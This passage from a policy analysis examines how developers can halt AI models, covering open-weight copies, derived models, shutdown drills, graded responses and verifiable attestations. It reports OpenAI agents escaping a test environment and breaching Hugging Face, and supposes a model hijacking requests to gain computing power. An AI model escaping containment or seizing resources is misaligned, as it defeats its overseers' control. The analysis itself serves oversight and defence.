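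Google's Gemma 4 has spread even more widely. In late July 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* page on Hugging Face listed 15 versions, which together had about 43 million downloads a month. Gemma 4 31B-it alone had 12.5 million. By then, other people had published compressed versions of that model, apparently 255 of them according to the page for one, Atomic Chat's *gemma4-31b-it-GGUF*.

For a whole family of models, even the number of derived versions is uncertain. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with roughly 200 more appearing each day. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000 in August. Alibaba may be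 counting models on other hosting sites.

A publisher can't tell from download counts how many copies of a model exist. One company's servers may download the same file every time they start, while a copy passed to a colleague on a disk isn't counted. But even cautious assumptions leave many copies. Suppose that only one in 100 of a month's 12.5 million downloads of Gemma 4 31B-it produced a lasting copy, and that holders deleted 99.9% of those 125,000 copies on request. That would leave 125 copies, and anyone holding one could upload the model again.

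### WizardLM-2 and Gemma

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it within hours. They had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test. According to a report relayed by Slashdot, Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication.

In those few hours, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. A hosting company, OctoAI, had also begun to offer it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", because Microsoft's researchers had made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral. Anyone searching OctoAI's service for "WizardLM" could have missed it. Another host, Novita AI, was still offering the model in October 2025, on a page titled *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

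Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because its staff had skipped a step, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Hosts therefore had little reason to remove it, and they might cooperate more in a real emergency. That would not necessarily prevent re-uploads, because a single person is enough. If n people have downloaded a model and each has an independent chance q of uploading it again, the chance that at least one does so is:

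1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 downloaders and more than 99.99% for 1,000. News of a withdrawal probably raises q, because people learn that the file will soon be scarce.

In 2025, Google removed Gemma only from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Gemma generated a false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn, which she called defamatory. Google said it had never intended consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use Gemma through the API.

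Google told Blackburn that the removal was a sufficient remedy. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) rejected this and said that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. That figure may count downloads rather than people, since one person can download a model many times. In July 2026 Google's page on Hugging Face still listed its collections of Gemma 1, 2 and 3. Google had closed one way of using Gemma, so a regulator who hears that a company has "pulled" a model should ask where the company removed it from.

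### What a publisher can still do and show

A publisher can reduce the use of a model after release, and it can document each step it takes.

| Step | Evidence | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop its own hosting | Shutdown logs and failed probes | Outside hosts and all downloaded copies |
| Ask large hosts to stop and to delist the files | Dated requests, replies and later searches | Downloaded copies and renamed uploads |
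| End licences where the terms allow it | Notices, and confirmations from the companies that had them | Copies whose holders ignore the notice |
| Warn users | The notice, and a count of the people who received it | Copies whose holders never saw it or chose to carry on |
| Publish a corrected version | Download counts for the new version | The old version |

The developer should start with the large hosts, because many users don't have the hardware to run a big model themselves. In June 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* listing named four outside companies serving Gemma 4 31B-it: Together, Novita, Featherless AI and DeepInfra. Within an hour of deciding to act, Google could ask all four to stop, and a regulator could then send them probes. Removing the files from sites such as Hugging Face also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a significant barrier to many casual malicious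 users, though removal cannot guarantee that users of an open-weight model will adopt a later fix.

The publisher can find files that need delisting by searching for their fingerprints. This works for exact copies like 42ailab's, which anyone can check against Sanfilippo's original, but fails once somebody splits the file or compresses it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes hidden signals that a developer can build into a model to keep its derivatives traceable, though these are harder to sustain once other people control the weights. It also suggests monitoring public derivatives and watching for abuse of similar models on the developer's own API. A publisher can learn something about misuse from these methods but cannot use them to stop a copy.

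Some licences give the publisher little power to stop people using a model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* allows anyone to copy, alter, merge and sublicense the model, and has no clause that lets Moonshot terminate the licence. Two of its terms could still help in a halt. Users must obey applicable laws, so anyone who ignored a government ban would also break the licence. A business that sells access to the model also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot could use that agreement to require the business to stop on notice. Smaller hosts and companies that use the model only internally would not need to sign one.

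Ending a licence gives the publisher grounds to sue. That will probably be enough to make a large company stop running the model, since it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but ending the licence does not itself stop the program.

A publisher can warn users directly only if it knows who they are. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives requires notifying users only as far as is practicable, which may not be far for open weights. People can download Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from Hugging Face without asking for the publisher's permission, so Google and DeepSeek can do little more than post a notice. A publisher that requires registration has a list of email addresses, but the list omits everyone who got the model from somebody else.

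### Fine-tuned, compressed and merged models

A developer can stop the fine-tuned versions of its model on its own service, because the weights typically never leave its machines. The main danger is that engineers will forget some of these versions, since each has its own name and may still be running long after the developer has retired the original. A training log that links every fine-tuned version to its original would let a tester choose a few at random, ask the developer to halt the original, and check whether those versions stop too.

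The developer has no such control elsewhere, and much of the use of open weights happens there. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads from Hugging Face were of fine-tuned models, 16% were of models that had undergone further pretraining, and 4% were of compressed models. Models altered at least twice accounted for 7% of downloads.

Merging makes descent especially hard to define. In its simplest form, a person takes two models with the same structure and averages their weights:

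merged weight = a × (weight in model A) + (1 − a) × (weight in model B)

An equal merge of two models averages their weights, so a weight that is 0.80 in model A and 0.60 in model B becomes 0.70. The merged file's fingerprint matches neither original. An engineer with all three files could probably show where the merged file came from, but that wouldn't settle whether an order to halt model A covers a merge that is half model A, or one that is one-tenth model A. Any fixed cutoff would be arbitrary, so it makes more sense to go by the reason for the halt and test whether the merged model has the same dangerous ability or fault.

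An order to halt a derived model also has to go to whoever runs it. Sea-Lion V4, a model for South-East Asian languages released in Singapore in late 2025, is based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily (人民日报). If Alibaba decided to halt Qwen, it would have to persuade people in Singapore to stop a model they regard as their own.

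### Models trained on another model's outputs

People disagree about whether a model trained on another model's outputs should count as a copy of it.

The argument for counting the new model as a copy is that it may have much of the original's ability. If a government halts a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, a second model that learned that skill from the first is just as dangerous, even though the two files differ.

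A model trained on the original's outputs is arguably not a copy, because it may share no weights with the original. It may also be a different size and have learned from several models as well as its makers' own data. If training on outputs were enough to make a copy, any model trained on recent web pages would be partly a copy of every chatbot whose answers people have posted online. The original developer usually has no access to the new model and may not know that it exists.

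The second view is more workable for a statement about halting every copy, because a developer can't account for every model that learned from its model's answers. But developers often train small models on the outputs of their large ones, and they can halt these. A regulator should ask for a list of them and decide whether the reason for halting the large model applies to them too. It might if the reason is a general skill, which the small models could have learned, but it might not if the reason is a secret flaw in the large model's weights.

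### Products several companies away

Suppose a clinic books appointments with an assistant it bought from a software supplier. The supplier sends the assistant's requests to a gateway, which passes them to a host that runs an open-weight model. If the model's publisher warns the host, and each company takes four hours to pass the warning on, the clinic will hear 12 hours after the host does, and its assistant may have been failing all morning by then.

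The Kimi K3 licence shows how little a publisher may know about such a chain. It does not require the separate agreement from a gateway that only relays requests to someone else's machines, or from a supplier that builds the model into a specific feature of its product. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" on screen, but the clinic's supplier is probably too small for that rule to apply.

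The clinic might also notice nothing. Gateways and suppliers often set up a fallback, so that their software sends a request to another host when the first one fails. The software may also choose hosts by price. In June, Together charged about two and a half times as much as DeepInfra for Gemma 4 31B-it, so choosing between them automatically can save money. If the first host halts the model, the software may send the request to a different model, which doesn't undermine the halt. But if it sends the request to the same model at a second host that has not acted on the warning, the halt has failed for this customer.

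The clinic sees an answer in both cases. To tell them apart, a regulator needs the supplier's or gateway's log of which host and model answered each request. A contract can require companies to keep these logs and switch off automatic fallback to any version of a halted model.

AI agents need more than that, because their logins and scheduled jobs remain active after the model is halted. If the clinic's assistant is an agent with access to the clinic's email, and its program switches to another model, the agent resumes work with the same goal and access. It may also have notes that the halted model wrote. If that model was halted for pursuing its own aims, those notes could influence its replacement.

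When a clinic uses an agent built on the model, the developer can't cancel the logins that the clinic issued to the agent. The clinic or its supplier has to revoke them, and should also pause the agent's program, cancel its scheduled jobs and read its notes before connecting another model. A developer can ask business customers to agree to these steps in advance, but a publisher of open weights usually has no contract with the businesses that use them.

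Some products will also be hard to stop safely. The display maker BOE built a model on Chinese open-weight models and uses it in its factories to detect tiny defects and direct equipment to repair them. If BOE shut down the model without a replacement ready, it might have to stop a production line. The House bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rule. That risk is easier to judge for a service with known customers than for a model that anybody may have installed.

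### Open release under a halt duty

A law that required developers to be able to halt every copy of a model would in effect ban open release, because no publisher could comply. Legislators could accept that ban, exempt published models, or impose a different duty on publishers. The House bill does not make clear whether it covers publishers.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for banning open release of only the most capable systems. It accepts that open weights have benefits, such as private use on a person's own machine, better support for neglected languages, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies, and it would allow open release in its two lower tiers. It argues that a developer who openly releases a top-tier model gives up every means of control at once. Strangers can remove the safeguards, connect the model to tools and pass it on, and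 the developer may never find out.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among the technology companies that signed a letter in July 2026 asking American lawmakers to leave open models alone and warning against "premature restrictions" (Greenberg, *Tech CEOs Defend Open-Weight AI Models to Lawmakers*). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that people need to run these models. But the suspension of Fable 5 in June gave customers outside the United States a strong reason to choose open models. No such order could have cut off a company that had its own copy, because nobody can halt that copy remotely.

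A ban in one country would also have limited reach. China's industry ministry counts over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. An American or Californian law would not have prevented that release.

The same competition makes some halts of closed models less effective. According to Hugging Face's autumn report, leading open models match the scores of the best closed models on some benchmarks within two to five months. In a web page design test, the open model GLM-5.2 even beat Fable 5. If a government halts a closed model because of what the model can do, an open model with similar abilities may appear within months. That delay could still be valuable, for example for repairing vulnerable software. Competition matters less when the halt responds to a fault in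 one particular model, such as a tendency to deceive its operators, because a rival's model may not share the fault.

In *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2026) told the Senate Commerce Committee that the government should require testing before deployment and measures against the risks found, with different measures for open and closed models. He added that no testing requirement should lead to a ban on open weights. This approach would direct attention to the period before release, when a publisher can still decide to withhold the weights. But if a test finds a serious danger that no available measure can fix, a regulator must either allow the release or block it, and blocking it would ban the open release of that model.

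How often that happens will depend partly on technical progress. Casper and colleagues describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for a hostile user to recover. In some studies, this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and in one of them the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. An attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is still unclear whether filtering can limit hacking, the ability that worried the government in June, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

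Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages, starting with partial access, and testing what it can do after deliberate tampering. A halt duty could build on both ideas. It would exempt less capable models and require publishers of the most capable ones to run the tampering tests while they still have the only copies, and to show the regulator the results before release. If a model failed, the developer could still sell access to it on machines where it can be halted.

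## Rehearsing a shutdown

A rehearsal shows whether the written shutdown procedure works for the copies that a developer and its partners run. It can reveal a forgotten region or a contact who doesn't answer the phone before there is an emergency. Nobody can rehearse halting weights that strangers have downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require drills, so even if it passed, developers would decide how often to hold them and how realistic to make them.

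### From a meeting to a full halt

| Rehearsal | What a success proves | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Staff know who decides, whom to call and what the contracts allow | Half a day for senior staff | Every fault in a machine |
| Component test | One part of the procedure works | Minutes of an engineer's time | Faults between parts |
| Halt in one region | Machines stop under real traffic and stay stopped | Spare capacity, or refused requests | Other regions and operators |
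| Full halt of a little-used model | The whole procedure works, including the partners' part | Disruption for that model's customers | Problems that arise only with heavy use |

In a discussion exercise, an organiser describes an emergency in stages and the participants explain what they would do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held its first such exercise on AI in June 2024. It took four hours, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants expected an attack on an AI system to require a different response plan from an ordinary hack.

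These exercises are good for exposing disagreements about when to act. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model. Participants debated when the attacks would become a national crisis, and how a government could act against a developer it had publicly funded. In the second round, the organisers added an equally capable open-weight rival, and the participants lost the leverage they had in the first. A developer could base its own exercise on the June phone call to Anthropic, in which an official demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes and, by the company's account, gave no details of the threat.

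A component test involves one real action. The developer might send a 3 a.m. page to the person who approves halts, block one machine's decryption key, or send a partner a signed test notice and time the reply. These tests take little enough effort to run every week.

Halting the model in one region affects real traffic. If R regions share the traffic equally and each uses a share u of its capacity, stopping one region raises the load on the others to:

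new load = u × R ÷ (R − 1)

If a model runs in ten regions at 80% of capacity and the developer shuts one down, the load on the other nine rises to 89%, and customers may notice nothing. If the regions start at 95%, the other nine would need 106% of their capacity, so some requests would fail. Automatic rerouting protects customers during this drill, but in a real emergency it would also keep the model available if engineers missed a region. The tester should therefore record where the requests went and turn rerouting off for part of the drill.

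One region is also a small sample. Suppose a developer has 40 regions, one of which has a fault, and tests a different region each month in random order. The developer would take 20.5 months on average to reach the faulty one.

A full halt of a little-used model tests the whole procedure at once, including the partners, the fine-tuned versions and the staff who use the model internally. The developer should pick a model that every major partner hosts, because a partner without a copy gets no practice. Even then, the developer would learn little about how the procedure would cope with thousands of running agents or a surge in customer calls.

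### What to time

The developer should time four intervals separately, as in this invented drill.

| Interval | Clock times | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to decision | 09:00 to 09:22 | 22 min |
| Decision to order | 09:22 to 09:31 | 9 min |
| Order to last output | 09:31 to 10:46 | 1 h 15 min |
| Last output to confirmation by every partner | 10:46 to 14:10 | 3 h 24 min |

The model kept running for 1 hour 46 minutes after the alarm. It then stopped, but the developer could not be sure of that for another 3 hours 24 minutes. Of the four delays, giving the duty manager authority to act shortens the first, having notices ready to send shortens the second, better controls shorten the third, and firmer contracts shorten the fourth.

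The record should list when each partner halted, according to its machines' logs. If a partner confirmed the halt at 10:20 but its machines produced output until 10:46, the developer learns that this partner confirms orders before carrying them out.

When staff know a drill is coming, the time from alarm to decision is a poor guide to how quickly they would decide in a real emergency. For a better measure, a few organisers can stage a realistic alarm without warning the people on duty, while one organiser stands ready to intervene before customers are harmed. The developer should report its slowest result as well as its typical one, since an emergency may well come when staff are slow to respond.

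### Responses short of a shutdown

Many incidents call for something milder than a halt. The idea of a graded set of responses for frontier models comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity. It sorts the options into five groups:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some or admitting only an approved list;
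- limits on how often people can use the model;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering its outputs;
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model to destroying it.

The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives adopts the paper's term in its "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

The main argument for graded restrictions is that a shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to competitors, so a company with no other option may wait too long. A company can impose a milder restriction early, on weaker evidence. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company finds that people are using its model in a campaign to destabilise a small country, so it brings back an hourly limit on prompts for everyone except approved safety-critical customers.

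Another scenario shows where a graded response falls short. A model starts hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users, who keep receiving bad answers. At five in the morning, with the chief executive and the head of security asleep, the duty team's leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. Restricting users works reasonably well against misuse, but when the fault is in the model, every copy left running may have it. The scenario would also make a good discussion exercise, because many companies may find that their duty manager has no authority to shut a model down without approval.

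Any worker on Toyota's production line can stop production by pulling the Andon cord. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as one example of shared authority. The arrangement suits a short pause better than a worldwide halt, where one employee's mistake could harm customers.

A developer should keep a separate test record for each grade of response. A company that suspends abusive accounts every day has thousands of successes with the mildest response but may never have tried the most severe.

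### Customers who depend on the model

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers had no time to prepare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives signed a letter asking the government to lift its order. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a blunt restriction can slow software repairs and "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

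*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to make their own shutdown plans. The developer can help by deciding in advance whom to warn first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest dividing customers into individual subscribers, businesses and safety-critical users, and contacting the safety-critical users first. An email is enough for most subscribers, but a hospital needs a call to a desk staffed all night. The developer should ring that number in its component tests.

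The easiest fallback is usually an earlier version of the model, but it may have the same fault. In the hijacking scenario, the company refuses to bring back any older model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour. The older model may also lack capacity. If the halted model handled 100 million requests a day and the older one has room for 30 million more, 70 million will fail, and the developer has to decide whose requests those will be. A test with one customer won't reveal this shortage, because it adds only that customer's traffic to the older model.

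Suddenly halting a model could injure people who depend on some services. Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to sort emergency calls. If the model halts five minutes after the warning and extra call handlers take 20 minutes to arrive, the service would be short of staff for 15 minutes while callers waited. It could close the gap by always keeping enough people on shift or simpler software ready. O'Brien and colleagues also mention falling back to human operators, and recommend writing such plans into contracts. They add that in some fields it may be safer to limit the use of AI in the first place.

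A regulator could let the ambulance service keep using the model for another half an hour. Inference would continue during this exception, so its terms should state when the exception ends. The service can't count on being granted an exception, though. In a third scenario from the 2023 paper, a company considers keeping approved customers connected but cuts them off too, because attackers could break into their accounts.

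The service should therefore practise working without the model. It could switch the model off for an hour on a quiet shift, with normal staffing and an extra supervisor, and measure how long callers wait. It should repeat the exercise on a busy shift once the first results suggest this is safe.

### A tested way to restart

People will order a halt more readily if they trust that the model can come back. A restart might go as follows:

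1. Staff identify what went wrong and explain in writing why it will not happen again.
2. Named people, including at least one who is not responsible for revenue, approve the restart.
3. Engineers check the fingerprint of the weights and load the model on a few isolated machines.
4. Testers try to reproduce the fault.
5. The developer admits a small share of ordinary traffic, then more, with staff ready to halt the model again.
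6. Safety-critical customers return last, because a second sudden stop would harm them most.

After any drill that stops real machines, the developer can rehearse every step of restarting the model except the first. O'Brien and colleagues want a very strict standard for bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe, preferably with outside auditors involved. They also recommend exceptions to contractual uptime promises, so that penalties don't push a company to restart too early.

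Getting permission to restart a model may take longer than the engineering. O'Brien and colleagues note that after AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine, it could not resume one of them until regulators in five countries had agreed. The developer of a model sold worldwide could face a similar wait if several governments had ordered the shutdown.

### What routine retirements show

Developers and cloud companies regularly retire old models, so they have already carried out many halts. Microsoft's 2024 notice about an OpenAI model, for example, allowed two weeks for updating customers' deployments. A completed retirement is good evidence that the operator can find and stop the deployments it knows about, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly, because customers have had time to leave and engineers can work through the regions one by one. A retirement may also cover only one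 operator, since Google sets its own retirement dates for the copies of Claude it runs.

A developer that is retiring a model can use its last day for a full shutdown drill. Most customers will already have moved to other models, so a sudden stop causes little disruption. The organisers can pick the hour without telling the duty engineers, send the order to every partner at once, and time all four intervals. Afterwards they should search for leftover copies. Any they find were missing from the inventory or the order, and the same mistake may affect newer models.

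The known emergency withdrawals were faster but involved very new products. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate more to withdraw a model once other products depended on it. A fast halt of a model that customers have used for a year would be much stronger evidence than a slow retirement or the withdrawal of a new release.

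### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August technical report describes in unusual detail how the company tried to stop the models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find a serious compromise and begin repairs |
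| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the model family has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model involved and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find and stop one more version from the family, which had little traffic |

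On 19 July, the first stop came 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems in that time. The last version stopped ten days after the alert and six days after staff had reported the family shut down. These were research systems with no paying customers to protect. A forgotten version with little traffic could keep running even longer at a partner, and a regulator sending requests from outside could not reach a version that only staff could use.

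The restart on 7 July was also premature. Engineers had repaired the faults they knew about, but the leaders of the response did not understand how the agents were working together. A requirement to explain the cause before restarting might have prevented the tests from resuming.

OpenAI then paused work on a much larger scale. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately when each type of work could resume, giving priority to safety research. The largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

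*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Outside experts estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop valuable work of its own, but it is weak evidence about halting a public service, because the company's products kept running throughout. The pause also confirms that a careful restart can be slow. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, safety lead Mia Glaese says OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

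### The 30-minute rule and automatic shutdown

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem in time, even if they have not proved that it is dangerous. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that something unusual was happening but let the run continue. That decision would have broken the new rule if the alert had counted as severe.

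If the rule had applied to the 19 July alert and nobody had been able to dismiss it, the pause would have come by 12:33, about five hours before the first actual stop. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Both figures rely on hindsight, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

The rule still depends on people answering their pagers and acting as the company expects. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, and sets "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems as the end goal. In August, OpenAI was still developing software to end a test if nobody responds to a page, and a tool to halt test runs across the company by type of work, agent or task.

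Automatic shutdown removes the delay between alarm and decision, but it also acts on false alarms. A system that watches 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 2,000 as severe would stop five harmless runs every day. A research team could tolerate that but an ambulance service could not, so it makes sense to automate shutdown for research uses first. If a human makes the decision instead, frequent false alarms may lead staff to dismiss alerts without looking. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of that used for the inference being monitored.

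False alarms can add to a developer's evidence because each pause they trigger is an unannounced test of the controls, with a real alarm and staff who don't know the outcome in advance. The developer should log the times and check that the activity stopped.

### How many drills are enough

Suppose a developer holds a full drill every quarter and all four succeed in the first year. The developer can then be 95% confident only that its shutdown procedure works more than about 47% of the time, because a procedure with that reliability would still pass four drills in a row about once in 20 attempts.

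| Drills, all successful | Reliability supported at 95% confidence | Time needed at one a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 1 year |
| 12 | 78% | 3 years |
| 29 | 90% | 7 years 3 months |
| 59 | 95% | 14 years 9 months |

No developer can wait 15 years, and by then its models, partners and staff would have changed so much that the early drills would mean nothing.

Component tests can supply the missing numbers. Suppose a halt needs four steps to work: staff approve it, the routers close, the machines stop, and the partners act. If the steps fail independently, the reliability R of the whole procedure is the product of the four separate reliabilities. The chance that n tests of each step all succeed is then:

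r₁ⁿ × r₂ⁿ × r₃ⁿ × r₄ⁿ = Rⁿ

If the steps fail independently, the chance that every step passes n tests is the same as the chance that n full drills succeed. Testing each step successfully 59 times therefore supports 95% reliability for the whole procedure, and weekly tests would reach 59 in under 14 months.

The least-tested step limits the figure that the tests can support. If the developer has tested three steps 59 times and the partners' response only four times, the supported figure falls back to 47%, because the partners' response could be the least reliable step. Developers will be tempted to repeat the tests they can run alone, so a regulator should first check how often each partner has taken part.

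The calculation also assumes that nothing goes wrong between the steps. One network failure could disable both the paging system and the router controls, or an order sent to every partner at once could overwhelm the two people who answer the partners' calls. Only larger drills will reveal such problems. A sensible schedule might combine weekly component tests, a halt in a different region each month, and a full halt every quarter, with some of each unannounced.

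A failed drill is useful if the developer repairs the fault and reports it. Earlier successful drills no longer count as evidence that the repaired step works, because they tested a different version of it. The same applies when the developer adds a partner or replaces its routing software.

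## Writing the statement and having it checked

The developer brings together the inventory, the custody record, the contracts and the test results in an attestation, as each covers part of its ability to halt its model. The attestation has to be specific enough for a regulator to prove it wrong, so it should state which deployments the developer can halt, how quickly, and how the developer knows.

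### What goes into the statement

| Part | What to write | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | The fingerprint of each set of weights, with every commercial name and approved compressed version | Naming a product that shares its model with another product |
| Date | The period in which the tests took place, and the day of signing | Signing when the order goes out, before the last machine has stopped |
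| Halt time | The slowest measured time from order to last output | Giving an average, or mixing measured times with promised ones |
| Evidence | The grade of evidence for each group of deployments | Describing the whole list by its best-tested part |
| Exclusions | Everything the developer cannot halt or has not counted | Hiding an exclusion in a definition |
| Signers | Names, positions, and what each person checked | Leaving the signature to someone who has seen only a summary |
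| Updates | The events that require a correction, and the deadline for each | Waiting for the yearly review |

At least two people should sign the statement. The engineer in charge of running the model knows whether the facts are right, and the chief executive can pay for whatever is missing. Signing gives the engineer a formal occasion to raise doubts, and the chief executive's signature makes it harder for the company to blame an employee for a gap that it refused to fund. An officer of each cloud partner should also sign for the deployments that the partner runs.

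The statement goes out of date quickly. A developer that adds two deployments a week will have 104 new ones after a year, and none of them will be in the original tests. A reasonable rule would make the statement expire after 90 days and require a correction sooner in these cases:

- within a day, if the developer suspects that someone has taken the weights;
- within a week, if a test fails or staff find a deployment that was not on the list;
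- before the change takes effect, if the developer adds a partner, publishes the weights or replaces the software that carries out a halt.

### A worked statement

Suppose a developer lists 195 deployments of a model called Release 3. An outside observer has watched 150 of them halt, and the developer has halted another 30 in its own tests. A cloud partner runs 10 more and has promised by contract to halt them within four hours, but has never practised it. The last 5 are in closed customer systems. A comparison with billing records suggests about 5 more are unlisted, with a plausible range of zero to ten.

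| Group | Deployments | Share of the 195 listed | Share of the estimated 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted while an outsider watched | 150 | 77% | 75% |
| Halted in the developer's own tests | 30 | 15% | 15% |
| Covered by a partner's promise | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Beyond reach | 5 | 3% | 2.5% |
| Unlisted (estimate) | 5 | – | 2.5% |

Suppose also that the slowest of the 180 tested halts took 1 hour 50 minutes, and that no test stopped more than 40 deployments at once. The strongest sentence this evidence supports is:

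> In tests between 1 September and 30 November 2026, we stopped all inference of Release 3 at 180 of our 195 listed deployments within two hours of the order. We never halted more than 40 deployments at a time, and nothing restarted until we allowed it. An independent observer watched 150 of these halts.

Everything in that sentence has already happened, so a regulator can compare it with the logs. A promise to do the same in future belongs in a separate sentence. The limit of 40 is important because an emergency would require the developer to stop all of them together, and a team that copes well with 40 might be overwhelmed by 180. The statement should then deal with the rest:

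> A partner has promised to halt 10 more within four hours but has not tested this. We cannot halt the other 5. We estimate that about 5 deployments are missing from our list, and there could be 10. We make no claim about stored copies that are not set up to run, stolen copies, or models that other people have derived from Release 3.

"We can halt all copies" would be false, because the developer knows of five deployments that it cannot halt. The claim would still be unsafe if it excluded those five, because ten of the remaining deployments depend on a promise, engineers cannot send an order to a deployment they have forgotten, and the tests did not cover copies on backup disks. Even if the observer had watched all 195 halt, the developer could truthfully claim only that it had halted every deployment on its list.

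A company's lawyers might suggest the wording "all copies under our control". This commits the company to almost nothing, because it can say that any copy it failed to stop was outside its control. The statement "We can halt 97% of our deployments" wrongly counts the partner's ten untested deployments as successes and ignores the unlisted ones. The tested share is 180 out of an estimated 200 deployments, or 90%. That share would be 92% if the list were complete and 88% if it were missing ten deployments.

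Percentages also give every deployment equal weight. The five closed systems might run on a few hospital servers or on hundreds of machines in a military network, so the developer should add what it knows about their size.

### How a regulator can check it

A regulator won't have the staff to watch 180 halts again every quarter, so it has to take a sample. The developer should first send the regulator a hash of the complete list, and the regulator then draws entries at random. Without the hash, the developer could remove an awkward entry after learning that the regulator had drawn it.

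The 30 deployments that nobody outside the company has seen halt need the most attention. Suppose three of them would fail a proper test. If the regulator tests n of the 30, the chance that it picks none of those three is:

(30 − n)(29 − n)(28 − n) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28)

| Deployments tested | Chance of missing all three faulty ones |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 15 | 11% |
| 20 | 3% |

Five tests would therefore miss the problem more often than not. The regulator should also have the partner halt some of its ten, since none of them has ever been tested.

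To find unlisted deployments, the regulator has to pick machines from chip allocation records or a data centre's floor plan and check whether each one that runs the model belongs to a listed deployment. If 2.5% of the machines running the model belong to unlisted deployments, a random sample of 50 machines running it would include at least one from an unlisted deployment about 72% of the time.

Some tests should come without warning. The regulator and the developer can agree on the terms beforehand. For example, a test could come at any hour in the next 60 days and affect no more than three regions, with a way to protect hospitals and other critical users. The regulator then sends the order through the channel it would use in a real emergency, which tests that channel too. If announced halts take 40 minutes but unannounced ones take three hours, the developer has to change the two-hour figure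 in its statement.
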